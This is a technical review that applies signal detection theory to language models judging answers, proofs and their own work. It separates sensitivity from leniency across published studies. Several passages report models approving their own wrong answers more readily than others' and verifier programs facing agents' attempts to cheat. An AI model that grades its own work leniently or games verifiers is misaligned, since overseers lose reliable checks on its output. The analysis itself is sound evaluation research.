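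If the first point came from a model grading other models' work and the second from the same model grading its own, only its leniency would have changed, but a researcher would report that self-grading damages its ability to detect errors. With a slope above 1, a more lenient judge would instead appear more sensitive. The size of this false change in sensitivity depends on the slope. The four models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* had slopes from .78 to 1.18 on trivia questions. At .78, the same change of criterion would lower d' by about 0.2.

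A slope other than 1 can be an artefact of pooling items of different difficulty. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) considered a case where half of the signal items are easy (3 standard deviations above the noise), half are hard (1 above), and all the distributions are equally wide. A fit to the pooled ratings put the signal mean at 1.88 and its standard deviation at 1.32, which corresponds to a slope of about .76. More data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. A benchmark that mixes trivial and difficult problems could easily produce the same pattern for a language model. d_a is still a fair summary of the pooled set, but the slope reflects the mixture of problems as much as the judge.

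### A rival model with a straight ROC

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured leniency with a model that has no graded evidence. Eleven language models graded short answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers, replying only "correct" or "incorrect", and human graders supplied the labels. The answers came from nine models, some of which also served as judges. The leniency figures don't separate a judge's own answers from the rest, so they mostly concern other models' work.

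In their model, a judge knows whether an answer is correct with probability P_c, and then gives the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P+ whether or not the answer is correct. It can therefore approve a correct answer through knowledge or through a guess, but an incorrect one only through a guess:

H = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P+

F = (1 − P_c) × P+

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c = H − F, and then P+ = F/(1 − H + F). For ten of the eleven judges P+ was between .69 and .99, and Thakur and colleagues concluded that the models tend to approve when in doubt. This may not be a fault. Their formulas assume that the answers a judge is unsure about are correct as often as the rest. Since the human graders marked more than half of each model's answers correct (between 56% and 92%), a judge would minimize its expected errors by approving every answer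 it was unsure about, which means a P+ of 1.

If P_c stays fixed while the judge guesses "correct" more or less often, H = P_c + F, so the ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1. Signal detection theory predicts a curve. In the invented example, H − F is .36 under the neutral prompt and .21 under the lenient one. By the threshold model, the lenient prompt therefore reduced the judge's knowledge by over 40%, whereas by signal detection theory it caused no reduction.

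They can disagree about real judges too. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B have the same P_c, .87. Converting the published figures back to rates gives an H of about .96 and an F of about .09 for GPT-4 Turbo, and .99 and .12 for Llama-3 70B. The usual formulas then give d' values of about 3.1 and 3.4. (This conversion isn't in the paper.)

One pair of rates per judge can't show which theory is right. Thakur and colleagues validated P_c by its correlation of .98 with Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, but both numbers come from the same four counts, so the correlation doesn't test the shape of the ROC. Their analysis of errors is more informative. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong entity, but only 34% of those that were under-specified. This pattern fits graded evidence well. A threshold model could also explain it by giving each kind of error its own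 P_c, and memory researchers use a version in which the chance of knowing differs between the two classes of item. The ROC for that version is still straight, but its slope need not be 1.

### The precedent of belief bias

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. In experiments on belief bias, participants judge whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises. "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore, all roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it because they believe the conclusion. *When more data steer us wrong* (Rotello, Heit and Dubé, 2014) gives typical rates from an experiment the three published in 2010.

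| Conclusion | H (valid, accepted) | F (invalid, accepted) | H − F | Equal-variance d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | .86 | .61 | .25 | 0.80 |
| Unbelievable | .68 | .32 | .36 | 0.94 |

For about thirty years, researchers compared H − F between the rows (the d' column was added for this report) and found it larger for unbelievable conclusions. They inferred that people reason better when they doubt the conclusion, and built theories to explain why, such as that people examine an argument closely only if they dislike its conclusion. But comparing H − F assumes the straight-line ROC of the threshold model. When Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings in 2010, the ROCs were curved, and believable and unbelievable arguments fell on the same curve, so the only difference was that people accepted believable conclusions more readily.

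Switching to d' would not have solved the problem, because d' still differs between the rows. A z-ROC with a slope of about .82 passes through both points, but a line can be drawn through any two points, so the ratings were needed to show that this one described the data. Trippas and colleagues report simulations by Heit and Rotello in which d' led to wrong conclusions only slightly less often than H − F did.

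The wrong measure can have practical consequences, as in the police line-ups that Rotello and colleagues also discuss. Researchers had judged the accuracy of line-ups by the ratio H/F. In a review of 72 tests, this ratio was higher when witnesses saw the photographs one at a time than when they saw them together (7.72 against 5.78), and about a third of US police precincts adopted the one-at-a-time method. Later ROC studies, with 5,411 participants, found no gain in accuracy and some evidence of a loss. Witnesses who saw one photograph at a time were just less willing to pick anyone. Strictness also raises H/F in the invented example, from 1.3 at the lenient cut to 3.1 at the strict one.

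Defenders of the threshold model replied that plain "valid" or "invalid" verdicts, which most of the research had used, do produce a straight ROC. They reported that their model fitted the older data better than the signal detection model did, and the 2010 data somewhat better, and they argued that belief bias is more than a response bias. A threshold model can still produce a curved ROC from confidence ratings, because people who know the answer may not always choose the top rating, and the ROC curves when their responses are spread over several ratings. For language models, a curved ROC from confidence ratings is therefore weaker evidence against Thakur and colleagues' model than a curved ROC from yes/no verdicts under several prompts would be.

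Trippas and colleagues later reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, allowing for differences between people and between arguments. They found that believability had no overall effect on the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. The ROCs were not systematically asymmetric either, which suggests that pooling had caused some of the earlier asymmetry and that d' is suitable for this task. The bias account has exceptions, though. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a 2013 study found that believability also affected accuracy under some conditions, such as complex arguments, unlimited time and reasoners of higher cognitive ability.

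Even a shared ROC does not show whether people lower their criterion for believable conclusions or find the arguments for them stronger. Witt and colleagues demonstrated the same ambiguity with the line illusion. Because of this ambiguity, Trippas and colleagues decline to choose between the two explanations. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a more elaborate model with two decision steps and favoured the explanation that people lower their criterion.

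### Getting graded scores from a language model

The simplest way to obtain an ROC curve from a language model is to ask it for a numeric score. This works with any model, including those available only through an online interface, and a score gives more detail than a verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that, in all eight settings tested, judges that scored other models' responses from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than judges that answered true or false.

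Models use only a few of the values on a long rating scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at exactly 100, so an ROC curve built from its ratings has no points between approving no answers and approving 68% of them. By Dai and Wang's measure, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 did for every model, while 0 to 5 was too coarse. The choice of scale can therefore change a model's apparent sensitivity.

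The probability of the verdict gives a finer score. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of the tokens (words or word fragments) that mean "yes" and divide by the total for "yes" and "no". In their data, 68% to 96% of these scores were within .02 of 0 or 1. Differences in the later decimal places determined much of the ranking, which rounding would destroy. The software also has to recognise the right tokens. In one model's vocabulary, a naive search for "no" matched 765 tokens, including "not" and "November", although the effect on AUROC was negligible in this case.

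A more serious problem is that the first token may not be a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, had small open-weight judges choose the better of two responses and reply with a single character. On the main benchmark, three judges from the Qwen3 family would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When a choice was forced from the first token's probabilities on those pairs, it was nearly always whichever response came first. Swapping the order of the responses changed the choice on 90% of those pairs, compared with 47% when the judge could finish writing. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions. If a yes/no judge has a similar default word, a forced reading would distort its measured criterion much more than its sensitivity. Even a judge that starts with a verdict may reach the opposite one after reasoning,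 which happened on up to 5.5% of pairs.

Limited access to model scores is another constraint. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder found this to be enough, but Villuri and colleagues had to leave out frontier models because the models' interfaces did not expose the underlying scores.

Repeated sampling doesn't require access to token probabilities. The researcher asks for the verdict several times, with some randomness in the replies, and uses the share of approvals as the score. The judge can also reason at length before each verdict. But k samples take about k times as much computation and give only k + 1 possible scores, most of which rarely occur when the model's probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a model says "yes" to one output with probability .98 and to another with probability .999, ten samples will all be "yes" 82% of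 the time for the first and 99% of the time for the second, so the two will usually tie even though their token probabilities would have ranked them. Each sample must also be a new verdict on the same output. Sampling new answers and checking whether they agree also gives a confidence score, but that score measures how consistently the model answers the question, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

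## Studies that count right and wrong approvals

Most studies of LLM judges publish no graded scores, only one pair of rates per judge, usually the true positive rate (H) and the true negative rate (1 − F). Few convert these rates into sensitivity (d') and criterion (c). *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) does so for 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. All other values of d' and c in this section are this report's calculations from published rates, and they assume the equal-spread normal model.

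### Early self-checks that approved nearly everything

The simplest way to have a model grade its own solution is to show it the solution and ask whether it is correct. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) gives results for GPT-3.5 checking mathematical solutions this way, which it credits to Ling and colleagues. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the model approved 98% of the correct solutions and 98% of the incorrect ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it approved 100% of both.

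The GSM8K rates give a d' of 0 and a c of −2.05. The MATH rates give no finite values. Approval rates this high are poor evidence that GPT-3.5 could not recognise its own errors at all. Every ROC curve ends at the corner where the judge approves everything, so judges with different sensitivities have the same approval rates there. Near that corner, their rates differ very little. For example, a judge with a d' of 1 that approved 98% of incorrect solutions would approve 99.9% of correct ones.

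Miao and colleagues then had the model check one step at a time, in four stages. The model first states what the step is meant to achieve, then picks out the earlier steps and facts that the step depends on. In a separate call, it tries to achieve the same goal from that information without seeing the original step. Finally, it compares the two versions and reports whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related. A solution with m contradicted steps and n unrelated ones gets a confidence score of 2/(1 + e^(m + 0.3n)), which is 1 if every step is supported and about .54 if one step is contradicted and the rest are supported.

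This score produced a usable ROC curve on all three datasets. As Miao and colleagues raised the threshold for approval, the share of approved solutions that were correct rose from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA (multiple-choice problems) and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. If the score had no sensitivity, that share would have stayed at the base rate at every threshold. So GPT-3.5 could produce evidence that separated its right solutions from its wrong ones, at least when it had to redo each step.

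It is harder to say whether the direct question failed for lack of evidence or because of an extreme criterion. On 100 MathQA questions, the average of the true positive and true negative rates was 66.7% for the full procedure and 55.0% for a single question about the whole solution. For a given d', this average is highest when c is 0, so the two averages imply minimum d' values of 0.86 and 0.25. But the judge answered "correct" to the single question most of the time, so its d' there may have been well above the minimum. For example, a judge that approved 99% of correct solutions and 89% of incorrect ones would also average 55.0%, with a d' of 1.10.

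### A loop that stops at approval

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for 100 block-stacking puzzles and check each plan under a separate prompt. If the checker rejected a plan, its comments went back to the planner, which tried again. The loop ended when the checker approved a plan or after 15 rounds. A conventional program that verifies plans exactly then checked whether the last plan for each puzzle was correct.

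GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so H is .98 and F is .84. These give a d' of 1.08 and a c of −1.55, which suggests some sensitivity and a very lenient criterion. The estimate of d' is rough because GPT-4 rejected only one valid plan. The log-linear correction lowers d' to 0.95, and varying H alone across its 95% confidence interval gives values from 0.3 to 1.7.

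A more serious problem is that the data include every plan the checker approved, but only those rejected plans that came in the last round. Suppose a strict checker approves half of the valid plans and a tenth of the invalid ones, and half of all new plans are valid. It approves 30% of plans in each round, so after 15 rounds it will have approved a plan for more than 99% of the puzzles. Scored on the final plans alone, it appears to approve 99.8% of valid plans and 98% of invalid ones. Its true criterion is +0.64, but the measured one is about −2.5.

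The published averages show how much the selection could matter. The loop ran for an average of 3.48 rounds per puzzle. If each round produced one plan, GPT-4 judged about 348 plans and approved 92, roughly a quarter. The count leaves out about 248 rejected plans. If all were invalid, the false-alarm rate over all the plans would be 38/293, or .13, instead of .84, and d' would be about 3.2. Some of the missing plans were probably valid, which would lower H, but nobody labelled them. The data therefore can't show that GPT-4 was a lenient judge of its own plans.

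They do show that its approval was unreliable as a stopping rule. Of the 92 plans it approved, 38 (41%) did not work. The loop solved 55 of the 100 puzzles, compared with 40 for a single attempt and 88 when the exact program did the checking. Valmeekam and colleagues add that the gain from 40 to 55 may be partly due to the extra attempts alone.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this selection by using a fixed set of outputs. Fourteen models wrote line-by-line feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then classified all of the feedback, including their own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The other eight models wrote none of the labelled feedback, and each of the six wrote only part of it, so the rates of right and wrong approvals mostly describe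 judgments of other models' work.

About 92.5% of the labelled feedback was valid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid items, but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the lowest hit rate and the lowest false-alarm rate of all the judges. The comparison below uses a hit rate of .96 and a false-alarm rate of .75 to represent the other judges.

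| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| H | .96 | .838 |
| F | .75 | .465 |
| d' | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| c | −1.21 | −0.45 |
| H − F | .21 | .37 |

Under signal detection theory, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than the typical judge at telling valid feedback from invalid, but it used a stricter criterion for approving feedback. Under the threshold model, H − F is the share of items a judge classifies without guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was nearly twice the typical judge's. As in the research on belief bias, only a full ROC for each judge could settle the disagreement between the two analyses.

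Whether the two d' values are nearly equal also depends on the figures chosen for the typical judge. If it approved 80% of the invalid items instead of 75%, its d' would be 0.91, and if it approved 98% of the valid ones instead of 96%, its d' would be 1.38. It is therefore safer to conclude only that Gemini 2.5 Pro's much better record on invalid feedback does not prove greater sensitivity.

It is also unclear whether the typical judge was too lenient. With 92.5% of the items valid and a d' of 1.08, the criterion that minimises errors is about −2.3, so a judge at −1.21 is too strict by that standard and would make fewer errors by approving everything. Jain and colleagues, however, wanted to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. False alarms raise that estimate and misses lower it. At the average base rate, the typical judge would approve about 94% of the feedback, close to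 the true share, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would approve about 81%. The judge with the largest error underestimated the valid share of one model's feedback, putting it at 75.2% when the experts had put it at 92.8%.

The clearest evidence of weak sensitivity is the set of invalid items that every judge approved. All 14 judges approved the same 26% of the invalid items, according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 29%), and all 14 correctly rejected only 2%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, each approving 75% of invalid items, all 14 would have approved fewer than 2% of them. Some invalid feedback evidently looked valid to every model, and a stricter criterion would help little with such items. Some of the items may also be mislabelled, which would produce unanimous approval too.

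The prompt may also have encouraged approval. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, and the worked example printed in the paper shows an item that the judge should mark as valid. Jain and colleagues did not vary either feature.

### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because a judge can't just compare the final answer with a key. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians labelled 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier error as incorrect. Language models then judged every step. Three of these judges had each written some of the proofs, but in these totals they were mostly judging other models' work.

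| Judge | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .944 | .213 | 2.38 | −0.39 |
| o4-mini | .975 | .477 | 2.02 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .882 | .214 | 1.97 | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .975 | .563 | 1.80 | −1.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | .982 | .859 | 1.03 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .984 | .899 | 0.88 | −1.71 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that weaker judges "cannot catch errors" and mark nearly every step correct. The calculation shows that both sensitivity and criterion change from the top of the table to the bottom: sensitivity falls by more than half, and the criterion becomes much more lenient. When most steps are correct, a less sensitive judge has some reason to be more lenient, but not this much. At this base rate, if wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, the best criterion is −0.14 for GPT-5 and −0.37 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's criterion is close to its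 optimum, while Llama 3.3 70B's is far below its optimum.

Judges can have similar sensitivity but different response biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini have nearly the same d', but they score 83 and 68 on the measure Pandit and colleagues use to rank judges, the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates. This measure penalizes any imbalance between the two rates, so much of the gap could come from where each model sets its threshold.

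The same verdicts can also look lenient or strict depending on the unit of judgment. Pandit and colleagues also scored whole proofs, treating a proof as approved only if the judge approved every step. GPT-5 then approved 85.7% of correct proofs and 6.3% of incorrect ones, which gives a d' of 2.60 and a c of +0.23. It was lenient about steps but strict about proofs, because one rejected step was enough to reject the whole proof. (It also got credit for rejecting a faulty proof when it had objected to the wrong step.)

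In an earlier study, *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge correct and incorrect proofs for problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, and found no sensitivity.

| Judge | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | .48 | .43 | 0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .52 | .50 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| o1 | .31 | .39 | −0.22 | +0.39 |
| o1-mini | .36 | .45 | −0.23 | +0.24 |
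| o3-mini | .26 | .31 | −0.15 | +0.57 |

The OpenAI models approved incorrect solutions more often than correct ones, and none of the five was noticeably lenient. The strictness may come from the prompt, which told the models to evaluate each solution rigorously and pinpoint errors, unjustified assumptions and missing steps.

The d' values are difficult to interpret because the correct solutions came from a website where people discuss competition problems, while the incorrect ones came from language models. If models prefer the tidy, fully spelled-out style of other models, or mistake the omissions in a terse human proof for gaps, their judgments would favor the incorrect solutions. This could offset any ability the judges had to detect errors. The study therefore measures how the judges respond to correctness and authorship combined. Mahdavi and colleagues also showed the models one correct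 and one incorrect solution side by side and told them that exactly one was correct. The models chose correctly 46% to 57% of the time. This rules out a badly placed yes/no threshold as the explanation, but the solutions still differed in authorship.

In *Hard2Verify*, models wrote both the correct and the incorrect steps, which removes this problem, and the judges were newer. More recent models do about as well. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and describes the gap as relatively small. These accuracies imply a d' of at least 1.45 and 2.32, respectively. The smaller models accepted more of the flawed proofs than the frontier models did under all three prompts tested, so their d' may be further above its minimum, and the true difference in sensitivity may be smaller than the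 minimums suggest.

### A model's own errors and other models' errors

*Hard2Verify* also breaks down the verdicts by which model wrote the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, a difference of 0.43 in z-scores. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in any other model's. A more lenient criterion for its own work would produce both the higher hit rate (correct steps approved) and the higher false-alarm rate (wrong steps approved).

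However, GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs, which suggests that Gemini's errors are hard for any judge to catch. Pandit and colleagues found that all three models most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs. To measure a judge's bias toward its own work, a researcher has to test whether the judge approves more of its own errors than its general leniency and the difficulty of those errors would predict.

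*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests six models on questions about medical images. It considers only wrong answers, so every approval is a false alarm. It estimates how much the odds of approval rise when the judge wrote the answer, after adjusting for the judge, the author and the dataset. All six models approved their own wrong answers more often than those three factors predicted. This is good evidence that the false-alarm rate (F) is higher when models judge their own work, but without the matching hit rates we can't tell whether the cause is lower sensitivity or greater leniency. The paper lists shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes.

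*PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, reports the AUROC of a verification method run with different models. Pooled across models, the AUROC was .821 for checking other models' answers and .726 for self-checking. This difference in sensitivity partly reflects which models did the checking, because GPT-5.4, the strongest judge, did all of it for the first figure, while the second averages strong and weak judges. The difference is smaller for individual judges. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of .821 on other models' answers and .801 on its own, and Claude Opus 4.6 had .689 and .648. Even these gaps may partly reflect how subtle each model's errors are.

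Larger datasets often omit self-grading. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses 413,562 verdicts on a multiple-choice benchmark to calculate the rates of right and wrong approvals for each pair of judge and author, but the judges graded only other models' answers.

### Two ways of checking one's own answer

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, report both rates for models that judge only their own answers. They trained small models to check and correct their own solutions to math problems, and compared two styles of checking. In "problem-solving" verification, the model solves the problem again and sees whether the answers match. In "confirmative" verification, it examines the answer without re-solving the problem, for instance by testing it against the conditions in the question. The rates below are for the models' first answers on 500 problems from MATH.

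| Model | Style | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Problem-solving | .873 | .330 | 1.58 | −0.35 |
| | Confirmative | .773 | .218 | 1.53 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2 7B | Problem-solving | .902 | .326 | 1.75 | −0.42 |
| | Confirmative | .762 | .300 | 1.24 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Problem-solving | .912 | .433 | 1.52 | −0.59 |
| | Confirmative | .828 | .320 | 1.41 | −0.24 |

Ma and colleagues preferred the confirmative style because problem-solving verification was biased toward calling answers correct. They suggested that the earlier solution influences problem-solving verification more. The table supports their claim about bias, since the confirmative style raised c by 0.33 to 0.37 in all three models. But it did not make any of them more sensitive, as d' hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B and fell by 0.5 for Qwen2 7B.

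These criteria may not reflect a decision to be lenient. A model that checks its answer by solving the problem again approves the answer whenever the two attempts match. Its false-alarm rate is roughly the chance that it repeats a mistake, and its miss rate is the chance that it fails to repeat a correct solution. If the model often repeats its mistakes and nearly always repeats its successes, c will be negative even though the model applies no threshold to graded evidence.

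Ma and colleagues also report each style's accuracy over all the checks in a solution, including checks of revised answers. On this measure, confirmative verification was 58% to 66% accurate, and problem-solving verification was 14 to 16 points more accurate. The confirmative figures are lower than either of the same model's accuracies for first answers, so the later checks must have been much less accurate. A model makes a later check only if it rejected its earlier answer, so later checks cover only a selected group of problems, as in the planning loop. The rates for first answers are therefore the better guide to how well a model judges its own work.

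*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a self-correction experiment. Models judged each of their own answers nine times and, depending on the rule being tested, revised it if any, most, or all of the verdicts were "incorrect". Rules that required fewer "incorrect" verdicts caught more errors but also flagged more correct answers. Under all three rules, the share of correct answers that revision spoiled was larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed.

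### Judges that reject too much

Leniency is common in these studies but not universal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic graders that developers use in training, concludes that language models lean toward accepting. In one example, a model judging answers to MATH problems had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% (d' = 1.41, c = −0.28). The review cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, as an exception. That model approved only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones (d' = 2.33, c = +0.89). The researchers made the incorrect responses in that test by corrupting correct ones, so the d' may not carry over to errors that models make naturally.

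In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid mathematical proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Nearly all of its mistaken rejections came from penalising valid proofs too harshly. On the same test, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. The smaller model had a higher hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate, so its criterion was more lenient. Which model was more sensitive depends on how many valid and invalid proofs there were. With 500 of each, the smaller model would have a higher d' (1.82 against 1.64), but with 300 of each it would have a lower one (0.60 against 0.80).

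Models are most consistently strict when they write programs to do the judging. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write code that checks whether an AI agent has completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Every model's true positive rate was lower than its true negative rate, so c was positive for all 19, including the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra. Most of the valid solutions that the programs did not accept received an explicit "fail" verdict rather than no verdict.

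Strictness also varied by task. Averaged over the models, the programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tool-calling tasks, 40.2% on coding tasks, and 27.7% on tasks that depend on the state of an environment. On the environment tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's program accepted none of the attempts to cheat, but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. A program that tests for one expected result will reject other valid solutions, even if the model would judge them correctly by reading them.

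## Studies that use a model's confidence in its own answers

Researchers have used three methods to get graded scores for a model's own answers. They have asked the model whether an answer is true and measured the probability it assigns to "true", measured the probability it assigned to the answer's words while generating them, or asked it to state its confidence as a number. The models in this section judge their own answers except where noted.

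### Asking whether an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the practice of asking a model for the probability that its answer is true. They tested four Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in passages, school mathematics and short programs. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True). The largest model's answers with a P(True) above .5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

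Without worked examples in the prompt, most values of P(True) were close to .5 and poorly calibrated. (A score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers that score .8 are correct, and likewise for other values.) Correct answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and raised AUROC much less. In signal detection terms, the examples hardly changed sensitivity but made it easier to place the criterion. If a score is perfectly calibrated, approving every answer above .5 makes the fewest errors, because an answer at .5 is as likely to be right as wrong. If the score is poorly calibrated, the same cutoff may be much too lenient or too strict, however well the score ranks the answers.

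The models had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging multiple-choice options that people had written. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own answers, or that those answers may lie close to the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects. They also had models of different sizes judge each other's answers. Judges of every size classified smaller models' answers more easily, a pattern that can occur without models being especially bad at spotting their own errors. The prompt did not indicate who had written the answer, so the experiment could not show whether a model becomes more lenient when it knows that an answer is its own.

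Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them improved its judgments on short answers. It helped less with programs and worked mathematics solutions, where two correct attempts can look quite different.

### The probability of the answer itself

A model also assigns a probability to each token as it writes an answer. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers, so researchers often average their logarithms instead. Kadavath and colleagues used the average because harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions, and found that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

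Cacioli's March 2026 study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, treated this average log-probability as the evidence in a full signal detection analysis. It tested three open-weight models: Mistral 7B Instruct, the Llama 3 8B base model, and a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, at each of seven temperatures. An automatic scorer marked the resulting 168,000 answers right or wrong.

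Temperature controls how random a model's writing is. The software divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. A low T makes the model write its most probable token nearly every time, and a high T makes it write less probable tokens more often. Before collecting the data, Cacioli registered a prediction that temperature would act like the rewards and penalties in experiments with people, moving the criterion but leaving AUROC unchanged.

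The table shows the results for TriviaQA.

| Model | AUROC at T = 0.1 | at T = 1.0 | at T = 2.0 | c at T = 0.1 | at T = 1.0 | at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | .738 | .773 | .809 | −2.85 | −2.40 | −2.07 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .620 | .713 | .764 | −2.88 | −2.69 | −2.56 |
| Llama 3 8B base | .751 | .836 | .857 | −2.51 | −1.92 | −1.43 |

On both sets of questions, AUROC rose by .071 to .146 between the lowest temperature and the highest. The predicted change was at most .016. Accuracy also fell, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base model on TriviaQA. Changing the temperature therefore did more than shift the criterion.

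Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of log-probabilities and stresses that the models' knowledge did not increase at high temperatures. The kind of errors they made probably mattered too. At T = 0.1, a model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia does so every time, with high probability. At T = 2.0, it occasionally answers Lima, and the low probability of that answer helps identify it as an error. Adding errors that are easy to detect lowers accuracy and raises AUROC, even though the original mistake is no easier to detect.

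### The model's own errors and random errors

The most important result for self-grading comes from a smaller analysis in the same study. Cacioli compared the probability each model assigned to the correct answers, as worded in the answer key, with the probability it assigned to its own errors. Sensitivity (d_a, the version of d' that allows for unequal spreads) was close to zero, and in most conditions the models assigned higher probability to their own errors than to the correct answers.

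When Cacioli replaced the models' own errors with randomly sampled wrong answers, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. Under the normal model, that corresponds to an AUROC of .89 to .99, compared with about .5 (chance) for the models' own errors. The correct answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the choice of wrong answers.

The main analysis is the fair test of how well a model grades its own work, because the model wrote both the right and the wrong answers. AUROC in that analysis was .71 to .84 at T = 1.0 on TriviaQA. The two figures above come from comparisons that are too easy or too hard. Random errors are too easy because a random wrong answer may not even be the right kind of thing, such as a person's name in reply to a question about a river. The comparison with the model's own errors is too hard because the wrong answers are in the model's own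 wording and the right answers are in someone else's. Cacioli concludes that the models do have information about the truth, but that the fluency of their own errors hides it.

A multiple-choice test in the same study fits this account. For 2,000 of the questions, the models chose between the correct answer and three wrong ones selected to resemble it in topic and length. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, although the scorer had marked little more than half of its open answers correct. The model rejected these wrong answers much more easily than its own.

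### A criterion without a verdict

The models in this study answered every question without approving or rejecting any answer. Cacioli built the ROC curve afterwards by sorting the log-probabilities into 20 equal-width bins and treating each edge between bins as a possible cut-off. If giving an answer counts as approving it, H and F are both 1 and c has no finite value. Any other value of c depends on where the researcher puts the edges.

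This affects how to interpret the temperature results. The study set the edges using the answers at T = 1.0 and kept them fixed. At low temperatures the models write their most probable words, so nearly every answer, right or wrong, lies above nearly every edge. This makes c very negative even if no model has become more lenient. The study introduces low temperature as the conservative setting, but c indicates the most lenient criterion there.

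Some values of c also appear to be at a floor. For Mistral at T = 0.1, c is −2.88, and both ends of its 95% confidence interval, computed from 10,000 random resamplings of the data, are also −2.88. Other intervals in the TriviaQA results end at −2.88 too, and none goes lower. An estimate not held at a limit would vary a little between resamplings, so the bins and the correction for extreme rates probably set a limit of −2.88. Cacioli doesn't explain how the fitted model's many cut-offs become a single c, so readers can't check the source of the limit.

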